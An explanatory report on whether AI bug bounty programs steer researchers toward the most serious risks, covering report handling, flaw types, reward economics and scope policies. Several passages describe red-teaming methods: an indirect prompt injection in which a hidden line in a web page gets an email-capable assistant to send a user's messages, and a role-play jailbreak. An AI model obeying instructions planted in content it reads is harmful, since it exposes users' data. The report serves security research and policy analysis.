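# Whether AI bug bounties steer researchers toward the most important risks

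## How bug bounties work and what can go wrong in AI products

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. Software companies use bounties to find flaws their own engineers missed, and many hire a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti to handle the reports and rewards. A vulnerability disclosure program is a cheaper alternative that accepts reports under stated rules but doesn't pay for them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid program and 36% had no public channel. The rest offered little more than an email address.

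AI companies adopted bug bounties from conventional software security, where a flaw is usually a coding mistake that an engineer can correct. Many problems with AI products are not like this. Critics argue that paying per flaw therefore draws researchers toward small, well-defined bugs and away from weaknesses in the design of AI systems and the behavior of the models. Evaluating this criticism requires knowing what happens to a report after a researcher submits it.

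### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher notices that the web address of each saved conversation on a chatbot's website ends in a number. She changes the number by one, and a stranger's conversation appears. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference, and it occurs when a server sends a record to anyone who requests it without checking whose it is. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI ran a promotion for flaws of this kind, with rewards from $400 to $13,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

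Before testing anything, a researcher should read the program's rules of conduct and its scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw it accepts. Anything else is out of scope and unpaid. OpenAI tells researchers to work only with their own accounts and, if a flaw exposes other people's data, to stop, report it at once and delete every copy. In exchange it offers safe harbor, a vendor's promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research. Piao and colleagues found safe harbor in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not.

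She now writes up the steps and attaches a proof of concept, a demonstration that lets someone else trigger the flaw. Her interests and the company's already differ a little. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) consulted 49 experts about the design of a common form for reporting AI flaws. The people who file reports asked for simplicity, and the people who receive them asked for detail. An AI developer may need to know the model, its version, the product she used to reach it and even her location, since laws vary from place to place. OpenAI now pays for the extra work. It values a reliable proof of concept because the demonstration isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and makes its impact clear (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

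The program then triages incoming reports by checking them, removing duplicates and grading them. On many programs, the platform's analysts first try to reproduce each flaw and confirm that it is in scope, closing reports that fail either check. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* instructs the company's staff to "trust but verify" the analysts' work. Above all, triagers want fewer worthless reports. Google stopped taking product reports for its open-source bounty on October 1, 2026, and blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had shut down their bounty in January for similar reasons.

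Platforms discourage low-quality reports by scoring researchers. Under the scale in HackerOne's *Report States*, a researcher gains seven reputation points when a company resolves the flaw she reported. She loses five if the company finds no valid, reproducible issue, and ten if it marks the report as spam. Her score doesn't change if the report is accurate but calls for no action, or if it closes because the triager asked for more information and 30 days passed. These rules are reasonable, but they make a speculative report riskier for her than a dull but certain one.

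Our researcher may also have reported the flaw second, and under the first-reporter rule a program pays only for the first valid report of a given flaw. HackerOne lets a company mark a report as a duplicate if someone else sent it earlier, if the company already knew of the problem, or if a single fix resolves several reports with the same underlying cause. This is plainly fair for the numbered conversations, which involve one mistake and one fix, but less obviously fair when one deep cause has dozens of symptoms, each found by a different person.

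If the report passes review, someone grades its severity. GitLab uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry formula that produces a score from 0 to 10. OpenAI starts with Bugcrowd's table of flaw types, then adjusts for likelihood and impact at its sole discretion. Researchers want a high grade, while companies want one that matches the damage they expect. Piao and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, list disputes over severity among bounty hunters' recurring complaints, along with slow replies and limited feedback.

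Payment depends on the flaw's grade. OpenAI's November 2026 table starts from a base amount, $100,000 for an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, and multiplies it. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a factor of 1.30 if the feature is new and 1.15 if the report is of high quality. The published total of $171,925 implies a further 1.15 for researchers at the top of the loyalty scheme. In OpenAI's example of a lesser flaw, a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, the payment rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Both totals are worked examples, not actual payments. Before the increase, a team at Parameter Labs got $5,000 for a flaw that let an outsider read private chats, roughly like the one our researcher has found.

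Engineers then write the fix, and on some programs the researcher tests it. If she later finds a way around the fix, HackerOne treats that as a new report. The last step is publication, normally through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. For confirmed flaws it may also reserve an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and it credits the reporter by name on request. The researcher wants that credit because a record of published findings brings her work, but the company wants the details kept private until the flaw is fixed. The stranger whose conversation she saw has no part in this process, though they would presumably want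 to know about the flaw.

### Four kinds of flaw

Each step in that sequence went smoothly because this kind of flaw suits the process. A broader definition is useful for AI products, so this report follows Longpre and colleagues, who define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of a system. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have harmed anyone yet. Once it has harmed someone, they call it an incident.

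The numbered conversations example is a conventional software bug in an AI product. The bug harms the customers whose chats leak. It has a discrete fix, meaning a change that removes the flaw. Once the server checks that the person requesting a conversation owns it, the trick stops working for everybody.

Prompt injection is text that an AI system treats as instructions against its operator's or user's wishes. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the system reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize a web page about gardening that contains a hidden line telling any AI reader to finish with a limerick. That is harmless, but if the assistant can also send email, a hidden line could ask for the user's last ten messages, and the user would be harmed after only requesting a summary. The company can filter out that particular line or make the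 assistant ask before it sends anything, but it cannot easily stop the assistant from treating other people's text as instructions. This is an architectural flaw, a weakness that follows from how a system is designed, so fixing one instance leaves the others.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or filtered it to refuse. For example, a chatbot that declines to swear may swear when a user asks it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. The user gets what he asked for, and Google (2023) excluded such jailbreaks from its bounty because they happen "in your own session". The pirate's swearing harms nobody, but instructions for a weapon can endanger people who have never used the product. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic proposed to count a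 jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Developers respond with more training or better filters, which make jailbreaks harder, but a new wording may still work.

An AI product can produce harmful or false output without anyone tricking it. For example, a museum's chatbot might tell a visitor that the galleries open on Mondays when they don't, causing a wasted trip. In more serious cases, the model slanders someone or treats them unfairly. The museum can correct the answer about Mondays in an afternoon, but the model will still tend to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions.

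Jailbreaks and bad output are both problems with model behavior, meaning what a model says or does, rather than flaws in the software around it. OpenAI keeps model safety issues out of its security bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view that classifies flaws by outcome instead of mechanism. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, and the company should pay for it either way. The stolen emails would clearly qualify, but the view is of little help with the museum example, where the answer is wrong but no security property has failed.

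### When the programs opened

OpenAI launched a bug bounty on April 11, 2023, that covered only security flaws and paid $200 to $20,000. Google published criteria for AI flaws within its existing program on October 26, 2023, and started a separate program for them in October 2025. On August 8, 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying for safety flaws in chatbot output, though Anthropic said it already ran an invite-only program that did so for its public models. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and attacks on AI agents. It pays for indirect prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time.

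### What "most important" can mean

Whether AI bug bounties steer researchers toward the most important risks depends on how one ranks risks, and there are at least three ways to do it.

One measure of a risk's importance is expected harm, the damage a flaw would do multiplied by the probability that it does it. In an invented example, a flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage has an expected cost of $1 million a year. A flaw that is certain to cost a thousand users $100 each every year has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. By this measure the rare catastrophe is ten times as important, but only if the 1 in 10,000 estimate is right, and nobody has a good way of measuring that probability for the worst misuse of AI.

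Another way to judge a risk's importance is to count how often people have reported actually suffering the harm. By this measure, a hypothetical catastrophe doesn't count until it happens. Piao and colleagues applied it to about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, while 5% of the companies accepted such problems in their reporting programs. However, the database relies heavily on press reports, which may cover a chatbot's offensive remark but miss a leak that a company quietly fixes. The true share of technical flaws is therefore probably higher than in the database, but the data can't show by how much.

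The remaining test is whether a finding would change a product's design. The limerick in the gardening summary hurt no one, and no incident database would record it. But if it led a company to deny email access to any assistant that has just read a stranger's text, that change would prevent a whole class of attacks. By contrast, the leak of the numbered conversations is serious, but the company would learn little from fixing it.

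A bounty program can do well by one measure and badly by another. Anthropic has offered bounties for universal jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and at cyberattacks. That target is sensible if risks are ranked by expected harm, but odd if they are ranked by recorded incidents. A bounty that pays promptly for reports of leaks prevents real harm to people but may never lead to a change in a system's architecture.

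Saying that bounties steer researchers is also a claim about what those researchers would otherwise have done. A company may leave a risk out of its bounty because its own staff or hired testers are working on it, so a risk outside the bounty's scope is not necessarily neglected. Piao and colleagues could not see such work because they studied published policies.

The critics' case rests on three claims: rewards favor flaws that are easy to demonstrate, researchers respond to money, and their extra effort goes disproportionately to the easy flaws. Economists measure the response to money by supply elasticity, the percentage change in bugs reported divided by the percentage change in reward. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% higher reward brings 5% more reported bugs. Elasticity alone does not measure how the extra effort is divided between easy and hard flaws.

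They also say that exclusions push researchers to publish immediately or to leave AI and hunt for bugs elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks do end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. But they attribute this to reporting channels that are hard to find, so these cases don't show that exclusions drive researchers to publish.

Finally, critics argue that other ways of paying researchers, such as invited programs, grants, retainers and research partnerships, work better. This claim is the hardest to test because a company that chooses whom to pay picks the better researchers, who might have done just as well under a bounty.

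## How per-bug rewards shape what researchers look for

A bug hunter can spend a free week on any program and any kind of flaw, but she earns nothing if she finds nothing. If money matters to her, she has to guess how much each target is likely to earn her for the time it takes. Critics who say that bounties favor flaws that are easy to demonstrate are claiming that these guesses lead researchers toward those flaws.

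### Expected pay per hour

Her guess depends on the reward, the chance that she finds a flaw in the time she sets aside, the chance that the program accepts her report, the chance that nobody reported the flaw before her, and the hours she puts in. Her expected hourly pay is

reward × chance of finding × chance of acceptance × chance of being first ÷ hours.

Suppose she can search for either an access-control bug like the numbered conversations or an architectural flaw, such as an assistant that obeys instructions in any document it opens. All the figures in this table are invented.

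| | Access-control bug | Architectural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of finding | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of being first | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hours | 20 | 100 |
| Expected hourly pay | about $28 | $1.80 |

The architectural flaw's reward is nearly seven times that of the access-control bug, but searching for it earns about a sixteenth as much per hour. Payments for it are also much rarer. A search for the access-control bug pays 19% of the time, or roughly once every 106 hours, while a search for the architectural flaw pays 0.9% of the time, or once in about 11,000 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Someone who depends on this income can't wait that long, so she would probably want an average of well over $28 an hour before taking it on.

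Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles her pay, and the company directly controls both the reward and the rules for acceptance. If the program accepted 90% of architectural reports instead of 20%, her pay would rise to $8.10 an hour at the same reward. To match her hourly pay for the access-control bug, the company would have to raise the reward about 16-fold, to roughly $315,000, at the current acceptance rate, but only to $70,000 at 90% acceptance. Acceptance rates tend to be low for architectural flaws and model behavior because many programs exclude problems that have no discrete fix.

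These figures are for a researcher who starts without a lead. One who has already noticed the architectural flaw in her day job would earn much more on average. If she has an 80% chance of confirming it in ten hours, her expected pay is $288 an hour, even if her report has only a 20% chance of being accepted. So we should expect some reports of architectural flaws, mostly from people who had another reason to be looking.

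The reward in the formula is the amount she can realistically expect, which may be far below the advertised maximum. The security company Sophos offers up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows protection software. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, seven valid reports on that product in 2025 earned a total of $9,600, and the largest payment was $2,000. Sophos also says some hunters favor plentiful, easy bugs, which it calls "not always aligned to the risks we most want to eliminate". Critics make the same complaint, though Sophos likes its bounty and has run a public one since 2017. Sophos doesn't say how many hunters do this or what they would have looked for otherwise.

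### Paying for the part you can measure

Economists have a general theory of what happens when an employer can reward only some of the work it wants. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employers have good, objective measures of output. The older explanation was that workers whose pay depends on output can lose money through bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others.

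Their best-known example is teaching. A school can measure test scores, but it has no good measure of whether children have become more curious. If it pays teachers a bonus for test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on everything else.

In the simplest version of the argument, a worker divides his effort between two tasks and cares only about how much he works in total. He puts all his effort into whichever task pays more per unit of effort. If the employer cannot measure one task, it cannot offer a bonus for it, so even a small bonus for the other task draws all his effort to that one. An employer who needs both tasks done may do best to offer no bonus. This works only if people will do some work without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed.

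An AI company can confirm in minutes that a bug exposed a stranger's conversation, but it cannot easily confirm that a researcher has improved its understanding of why an assistant mistakes text in documents for commands. Bounties pay for finding leaks, so researchers who could do either kind of work will look for leaks.

However, bounty hunters don't owe a company their time the way employees do. A teacher who lost a bonus would still be in the classroom and would presumably go back to teaching the whole subject. If a company ended its bounty, the hunters would move to another company's program, and the system's design would get no more attention than before. The bounty does harm only when it occupies people who would otherwise have studied that design.

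Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice also partly supports the companies. They recommended separating the tasks, so that some workers do the measurable work under strong incentives while others do the hard-to-measure work for a steady wage. A company that offers bounties for access-control bugs and has salaried staff examine its architecture is following that advice. The critics have a stronger case if few people can examine the architecture and most of them work outside the company. Someone then has to pay those outsiders for their time rather than per bug.

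### The race against attackers

The multitask argument involves only a company and its researchers, but some flaws also attract criminals. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model researchers and attackers racing to find the same severe bug.

A software company first chooses when to release its product and how much to pay for severe and for minor bugs. Expert researchers, less expert researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search. Attackers care only about severe bugs, and the less expert researchers can find only minor ones. Whoever finds a severe bug first takes the whole prize, because the company pays only the first person to report it and an attack usually alerts the company, which then fixes the bug.

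If eight experts and two attackers search equally hard, each has a 10% chance of finding the bug first, so the attackers together have a 20% chance. A higher bounty makes the experts search harder, which lowers the attackers' chance. The company pays more in bounties but suffers fewer breaches. In the model, whenever a bounty for severe bugs makes sense, it raises the company's profit because it replaces some of the risk of a very large loss with a modest payment.

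The model also contains a version of the multitask effect, in which the harder an expert works on severe bugs, the harder it becomes for her to look for minor ones too. If the severe bounty is high enough, she ignores minor bugs and leaves them to less expert researchers. Gal-Or and colleagues focus on this case because they have heard that it describes most expert hunters. Here the diversion of effort is good for the company. Strong incentives draw researchers toward whatever is rewarded, which can be the serious bugs if the company is able to set bounties for them.

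In the model, the company sets that price to serve its own interests. Its best bounty for a severe bug rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar that a breach would cost it. The bounty also rises with the attackers' expected proceeds, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of recognition the researcher gets for finding the bug. The cost of a breach includes repairs, fines, lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and lost customers. It doesn't include harm to other people unless that harm also hurts the company.

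For example, suppose a flaw would cost the company $1 million and cost strangers $9 million that they never recover. The company's bounty would reflect only the $1 million. Gal-Or and colleagues say they are describing a profit-maximizing company, not recommending the best policy for society. But leaving out strangers' losses matters a great deal if one ranks risks by expected harm, since the worst misuse of AI would mostly harm people who are not the developer's customers. A company could set bounties that maximize its profit and still pay too little for finding those risks.

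The model also assumes that once someone reports a bug, the company fixes it and attackers can no longer use it. This holds for the numbered conversations but not for an architectural flaw.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for its most sensitive products went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used the increase to measure how researchers respond to higher rewards. Most of the paper's team worked at Google, so they had access to internal records.

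They collected every distinct vulnerability reported between January 2023 and December 2024, a total of 957 bugs from 487 researchers. They removed bugs that came from grants and live hacking events, because Google often aims these at its best researchers. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programs, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software, whose rewards had stayed much the same since 2022.

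Wang and colleagues defined a valuable bug in three ways. *Tier* is based on the product the researcher attacked, and the top tier covers products where a flaw would have global impact. *Severity* is how bad the attack itself is. *High merit* is a label Google's reviewers give to reports of exceptional quality.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
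| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

The total rose by about 37%, but it is not clear that the higher rewards caused this. To separate their effect from existing trends, Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. For all bugs, the jump was about 10 a month, with an interval from −8 to 28, so it could easily have been zero. For top-tier bugs, it was 2.3 a month, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. They consider the top-tier result the closest thing in the study to causal evidence. The comparison programs showed no significant change in any kind of bug.

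An elasticity of 7.24 is startling and should be interpreted with care, because there was about one top-tier bug every three months before the increase. I worked out that rate from changes in the top tier's share of all bugs.

There were so few top-tier reports to begin with that a handful more would multiply the count, which is why the interval runs from 2 to 32. It is safe to conclude that the number of these reports rose by a larger percentage than the rewards for them did.

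The elasticities are also rough because Wang and colleagues calculated them from the average amount Google paid per bug, which depends on which bugs came in as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programs, the average payment rose by 76% even though the posted rewards hardly changed. In the main program, part of the 177% rise in the average payment must reflect the shift toward higher-paying bugs, so the elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs is probably too low.

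Companies may find it easier to steer researchers toward particular products than toward more severe bugs. A researcher can see in Google's table which targets pay best before she chooses one, but she doesn't know how severe a flaw will be until she has found it. Average payments for high-severity bugs more than tripled, while reports of them rose by 55%, a much weaker response.

Researchers shifted their attention from bugs in the middle to the top tier. The share of reports about ordinary Google products fell by about half, and the share of medium-severity bugs fell by about a tenth. The share in the lowest tier didn't fall, and the share of low-severity bugs rose, though it remained small.

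Two groups produced the extra valuable bugs. Existing participants found more top-tier and high-merit bugs than before, so the money seems to have redirected their efforts. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive, and most of those who found valuable bugs had not come from Google's other programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two types of researcher. Professionals hunt bugs for a living and go where the rewards are higher. Incidental researchers come across flaws while using a product and report them if the reward justifies the effort of writing them up, so doubling the reward does little to increase the number of flaws they find.

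This is the best available evidence that money moves bug hunters toward more serious work, and it counts against the idea that higher rewards mainly draw extra effort to easy flaws. But it covers one company for six months. Some bugs take longer than that to find, and the supply of findable ones may run out, since top-tier and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025. Google announced its separate cloud program in October 2024, in the middle of the period. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, but the number of top-tier and high-merit bugs still did. Rival companies may also have changed their offers in ways that Wang and colleagues didn't detect.

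The study also can't show how researchers respond to higher rewards for AI flaws. Google's abuse program, which added AI products in 2025, was one of the comparison programs, whose rewards didn't change. In July 2024, Google raised rewards only for conventional vulnerabilities it already accepted, so in terms of the formula, it raised the reward where the chance of acceptance was already good.

### Why other studies find a weak response

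The earlier standard estimate, from Sridhar and Ng's *Hacking for good* (2021), was much less encouraging. They analyzed more than 3,800 monthly observations and over 50,000 valid reports from HackerOne programs between August 2014 and January 2020, and estimated a supply elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program. That program received four valid reports a month, so doubling its bounties would bring in about one extra report every two months.

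Sridhar and Ng concluded that hackers "are largely motivated by non-monetary factors" such as experience, reputation and altruism. They took this as good news for small companies, which can't afford large rewards. They also found that a company's revenue and Twitter following made almost no practical difference to the number of reports, and that older programs received fewer reports, presumably because hunters had already found the easy bugs.

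They had no measure of how severe the bugs were, and said their estimate was probably too low because of this. If a program pays more because its remaining bugs are hard to find, it will receive few reports despite its generous rewards. They used statistical instruments to deal with reverse causation in two other variables, the time a company takes to resolve reports and the arrival of new programs, but not in the bounty itself. Companies that raise their rewards because reports have declined would therefore also lower the estimate.

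Survey evidence gives a different picture of motives. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Rewards and the opportunity to learn were the most important benefits. Reputation was among the least important motivators, which Akgul describes as surprising. The worst problems were unresponsive companies and disputes. Learning is therefore a strong motive besides money, though people may misjudge what would actually change their behavior.

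The two estimates of elasticity conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' figure for all bugs, 0.21, is almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's, even though the programs, years and methods differed. The large elasticities appear only for the most valuable bugs, which Sridhar and Ng could not separate out.

Counting bugs can also hide a change in what researchers look for. Suppose a hunter finds ten minor bugs a month. Her program triples the reward for serious bugs, so she switches to those and finds two a month. The reward worked as the company intended, but in a study that only counted reports, the 80% drop would look like a sign that higher pay had discouraged her.

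The mix of participants probably matters too. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care little about price because they want exposure, while the best hackers care more because they have plenty of other options. This fits Wang and colleagues' distinction between professional and incidental researchers. If most participants are incidental, the average response to higher rewards will be weak, even though a small group of experts responds strongly. Higher rewards may therefore be worthwhile for attracting the people who find the worst bugs, even if they look wasted on average.

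Learning could steer AI researchers toward architectural flaws or away from them. An architectural flaw may teach a researcher more than her fiftieth access-control bug, so she may value the work even at $1.80 an hour. The formula could include a dollar value for what she learns. If she puts that at $30 an hour, she will choose the architectural flaw. The value of learning probably explains some of the unpaid work people do on AI models. But a company can't rely on it as it can on a price list, and a researcher who has learned what she wanted to know has no particular reason to write up her findings for the company.

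### Cheap reports and the cost of keeping them out

Everything so far applies to reports that take real work, but with AI some reports take almost none. Suppose someone spends ten minutes having a chatbot write up a plausible flaw and submits it without checking. If the report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, the expected pay is $60 an hour. These figures are invented, but that is more than twice the pay for finding a genuine access-control bug. The company has to check about a hundred such reports to find one that deserves payment.

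The curl project responded by ending its bounty in January 2026. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) notes that curl's maintainer had acknowledged months earlier that even a lower reward would put off some highly skilled researchers. GitHub kept its bounty but tightened the rules in May 2026. It now requires a working demonstration of each bug and holds researchers more strictly to the program's scope.

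Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks and announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.

Requiring a demonstration works well against the invented ten-minute report. If the demonstration adds an hour of work, expected pay for that report drops from $60 an hour to under $9, while pay for a genuine access-control bug falls only from about $28 an hour to $27. The requirement is harsher on findings that are unsafe or difficult to demonstrate. Oyama and colleagues cite a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and triagers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

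Oyama and colleagues asked whether such rules help the companies that run bounties. They extended Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's race model with a cost to researchers of taking part and a cost to the company of processing reports. In the model, researchers join as long as they expect to earn enough to cover the cost of taking part. When the platform raises that cost, some experts leave until the rest, facing less competition, earn enough to stay.

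Attackers don't use the platform, so they pay nothing. With fewer experts searching, attackers find more of the severe bugs first, and the company suffers more breaches. But the company also receives fewer reports and spends less on checking them. Whether the rules help depends on whether these savings outweigh the harm from the additional breaches.

In Oyama and colleagues' main example, the rules shrink the pool of experts from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs nothing, the rules leave the company worse off. As the burden of checking rises, the company's losses shrink, and past a certain threshold it is better off with the rules. Oyama and colleagues varied the assumptions in thirteen ways and found a threshold every time, although in some cases the rules drove out every expert. The threshold was higher for companies with more to lose from a breach, so the rules are most likely to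 hurt the companies that most need the experts.

The damage may also be hard to notice. The experts who remain each find more bugs because they have fewer rivals and search harder. A platform that tracks earnings or success per researcher would see an improvement even as the company received fewer reports of severe bugs.

All this assumes that the company leaves its bounty unchanged when the rules change. In the main example, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from entry costs, because it can pay less if it wants fewer experts.

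Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that a company could apply to its own records. The company multiplies the drop in valid severe reports by the cost of a breach, and if it saved more than that on checking and bounties, the rules helped. For example, a company that saves $300,000 and loses two severe reports has gained if a breach would cost $100,000. If a breach would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found those two bugs.

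That uncertainty affects both models, which assume that researchers and attackers look for the same bugs. But Oyama and colleagues cite RAND research in which the chance of two parties finding the same vulnerability was under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over fourteen years. If attackers mostly look elsewhere, losing experts does less harm than the model implies. The model's numbers are also illustrative, not estimated from data. And it leaves out worthless reports, because the only reports the company processes come from the experts' genuine searching. The rules were meant to keep out worthless reports, so the model probably understates what they achieve.

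### Whether AI will push people toward harder flaws

More hopefully, if AI tools can find the easy bugs, the first-reporter rule might force people to look for harder ones to earn anything. Suppose AI cuts the time to find the access-control bug from 20 hours to 5. If nothing else changed, the hunter's average pay would rise to about $113 an hour. But other hunters have the same tools, so her chance of being first falls. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.1, she averages about $16 an hour.

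That is much less than $113, but still nine times the $1.80 she would earn from the architectural flaw. The two would pay the same only if her chance of being first fell to about 1 in 90. If the program accepted 90% of architectural reports, they would pay the same at 1 in 20. On these invented figures, competition from AI would move people toward architectural flaws much sooner if programs were willing to accept them.

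AI tools also find hard bugs. Sophos notes that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, has found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. If AI makes hard conventional bugs easier to find too, a skilled hunter may use it to find more of them and never need to examine the design of AI systems.

Michael Skelton, who runs operations at Bugcrowd, told Sophos that skilled hunters find one way around an authorization check and then use AI to try it across all of a customer's systems. Bugs that once took years to surface in a program can now appear within hours or days. So AI has so far made some of the best hunters more productive at finding access-control bugs, which already paid well. Skelton gave no figures, and he was describing the reports Bugcrowd receives, not how hunters divide their time.

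In Google's records for 2025, the total number of bugs kept rising through September, and more new researchers joined. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether this was a delayed response to the 2024 rewards or was caused by AI tools or by the new bounties and higher rewards that other companies introduced that year. They report that high-merit bugs also increased in the comparison programs, and that most of the additional ones concerned AI products that Google had just added to the abuse program's scope.

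## Which AI flaws bounty rules accept and reject

Researchers can earn money only for the kinds of flaws a bounty program accepts. Companies largely decide this in advance and publish lists of what is in and out of scope, so anyone can check which AI flaws they pay for.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI companies, which they compiled from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm. The list included developers of AI models, makers of AI apps and suppliers of tools for training models, but not companies that sell AI advice or merely put a chatbot on their website. For each company, the team checked the main bounty platforms, search engine results, the company's own site, and the small text files where many websites list a security contact.

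Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, though about a quarter of those published a statement about their security. The other 168 had some kind of policy or contact, but only 48, or 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI flaws. Among developers of AI models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel.

To compare the 48 policies, the team split their text about AI into 422 passages and labeled each by subject. Two people independently labeled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The lead researcher labeled the rest. The team then counted how often the policies put each kind of flaw in or out of scope, for a total of 140 mentions. The table shows the most relevant kinds.

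| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level flaws | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

System-level flaws are those a policy describes by what the attacker achieves, such as reading another customer's data. Model extraction means stealing a model or using its answers to copy it. Hallucination is false output, such as the answer that sent the museum visitor out on a Monday.

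The percentages are imprecise. If one more company had accepted hallucinations, their acceptance rate would have doubled to 29%. Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucinations elsewhere in the paper, which would match one acceptance in six mentions, and they give both 42% and 45% for harmful output. The ranking is more reliable than the individual figures, because one or two miscounted policies couldn't explain the gap between 29 of 32 and 3 of 11.

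The table also covers only companies that chose to mention a flaw. A company tired of receiving jailbreak reports has more reason to name jailbreaks in its policy than a company that would pay for a serious jailbreak. Piao and colleagues count 115 companies that accept reports but have written nothing about AI, and some of these accept AI flaws in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules but fixed a flaw that let attackers run code on a user's machine through prompt injection.

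How a researcher describes a flaw may matter as much as the flaw itself. Suppose she plants the hidden line in the gardening page and it makes an assistant hand over a stranger's email. She could report this as unauthorized access to data, which all nine policies that mention it accept, or as prompt injection, which four of 14 reject. Piao and colleagues observe that companies mostly accept flaws defined by the security property they break and often reject those defined by a technique or by harm outside traditional security.

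The team collected these policies by August 2025, so the table predates both Google's separate AI program and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. At the time, OpenAI was one of eight companies that sent reports of AI problems to a separate channel that didn't pay. Policies were also changing quickly, with seven companies revising their AI rules in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024.

### How programs price the flaws they accept

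Only 33 of the bounties published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI flaws as for conventional ones. Four paid less for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and nine paid more, often because they classed their AI products as core assets. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

29 of the 33 programs posted prices for AI flaws at least as high as those for most comparable conventional flaws. This suggests that companies don't steer researchers away from AI mainly by underpaying. Acceptance rules probably have more influence, since a high price doesn't help a researcher whose finding is out of scope. However, when AI and conventional flaws share a price list, the reward still depends on the severity grade, and a company that doubts a flaw's impact can give it a low one. Piao and colleagues studied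 posted prices, not what companies paid.

### Comparing the rules with incidents and research

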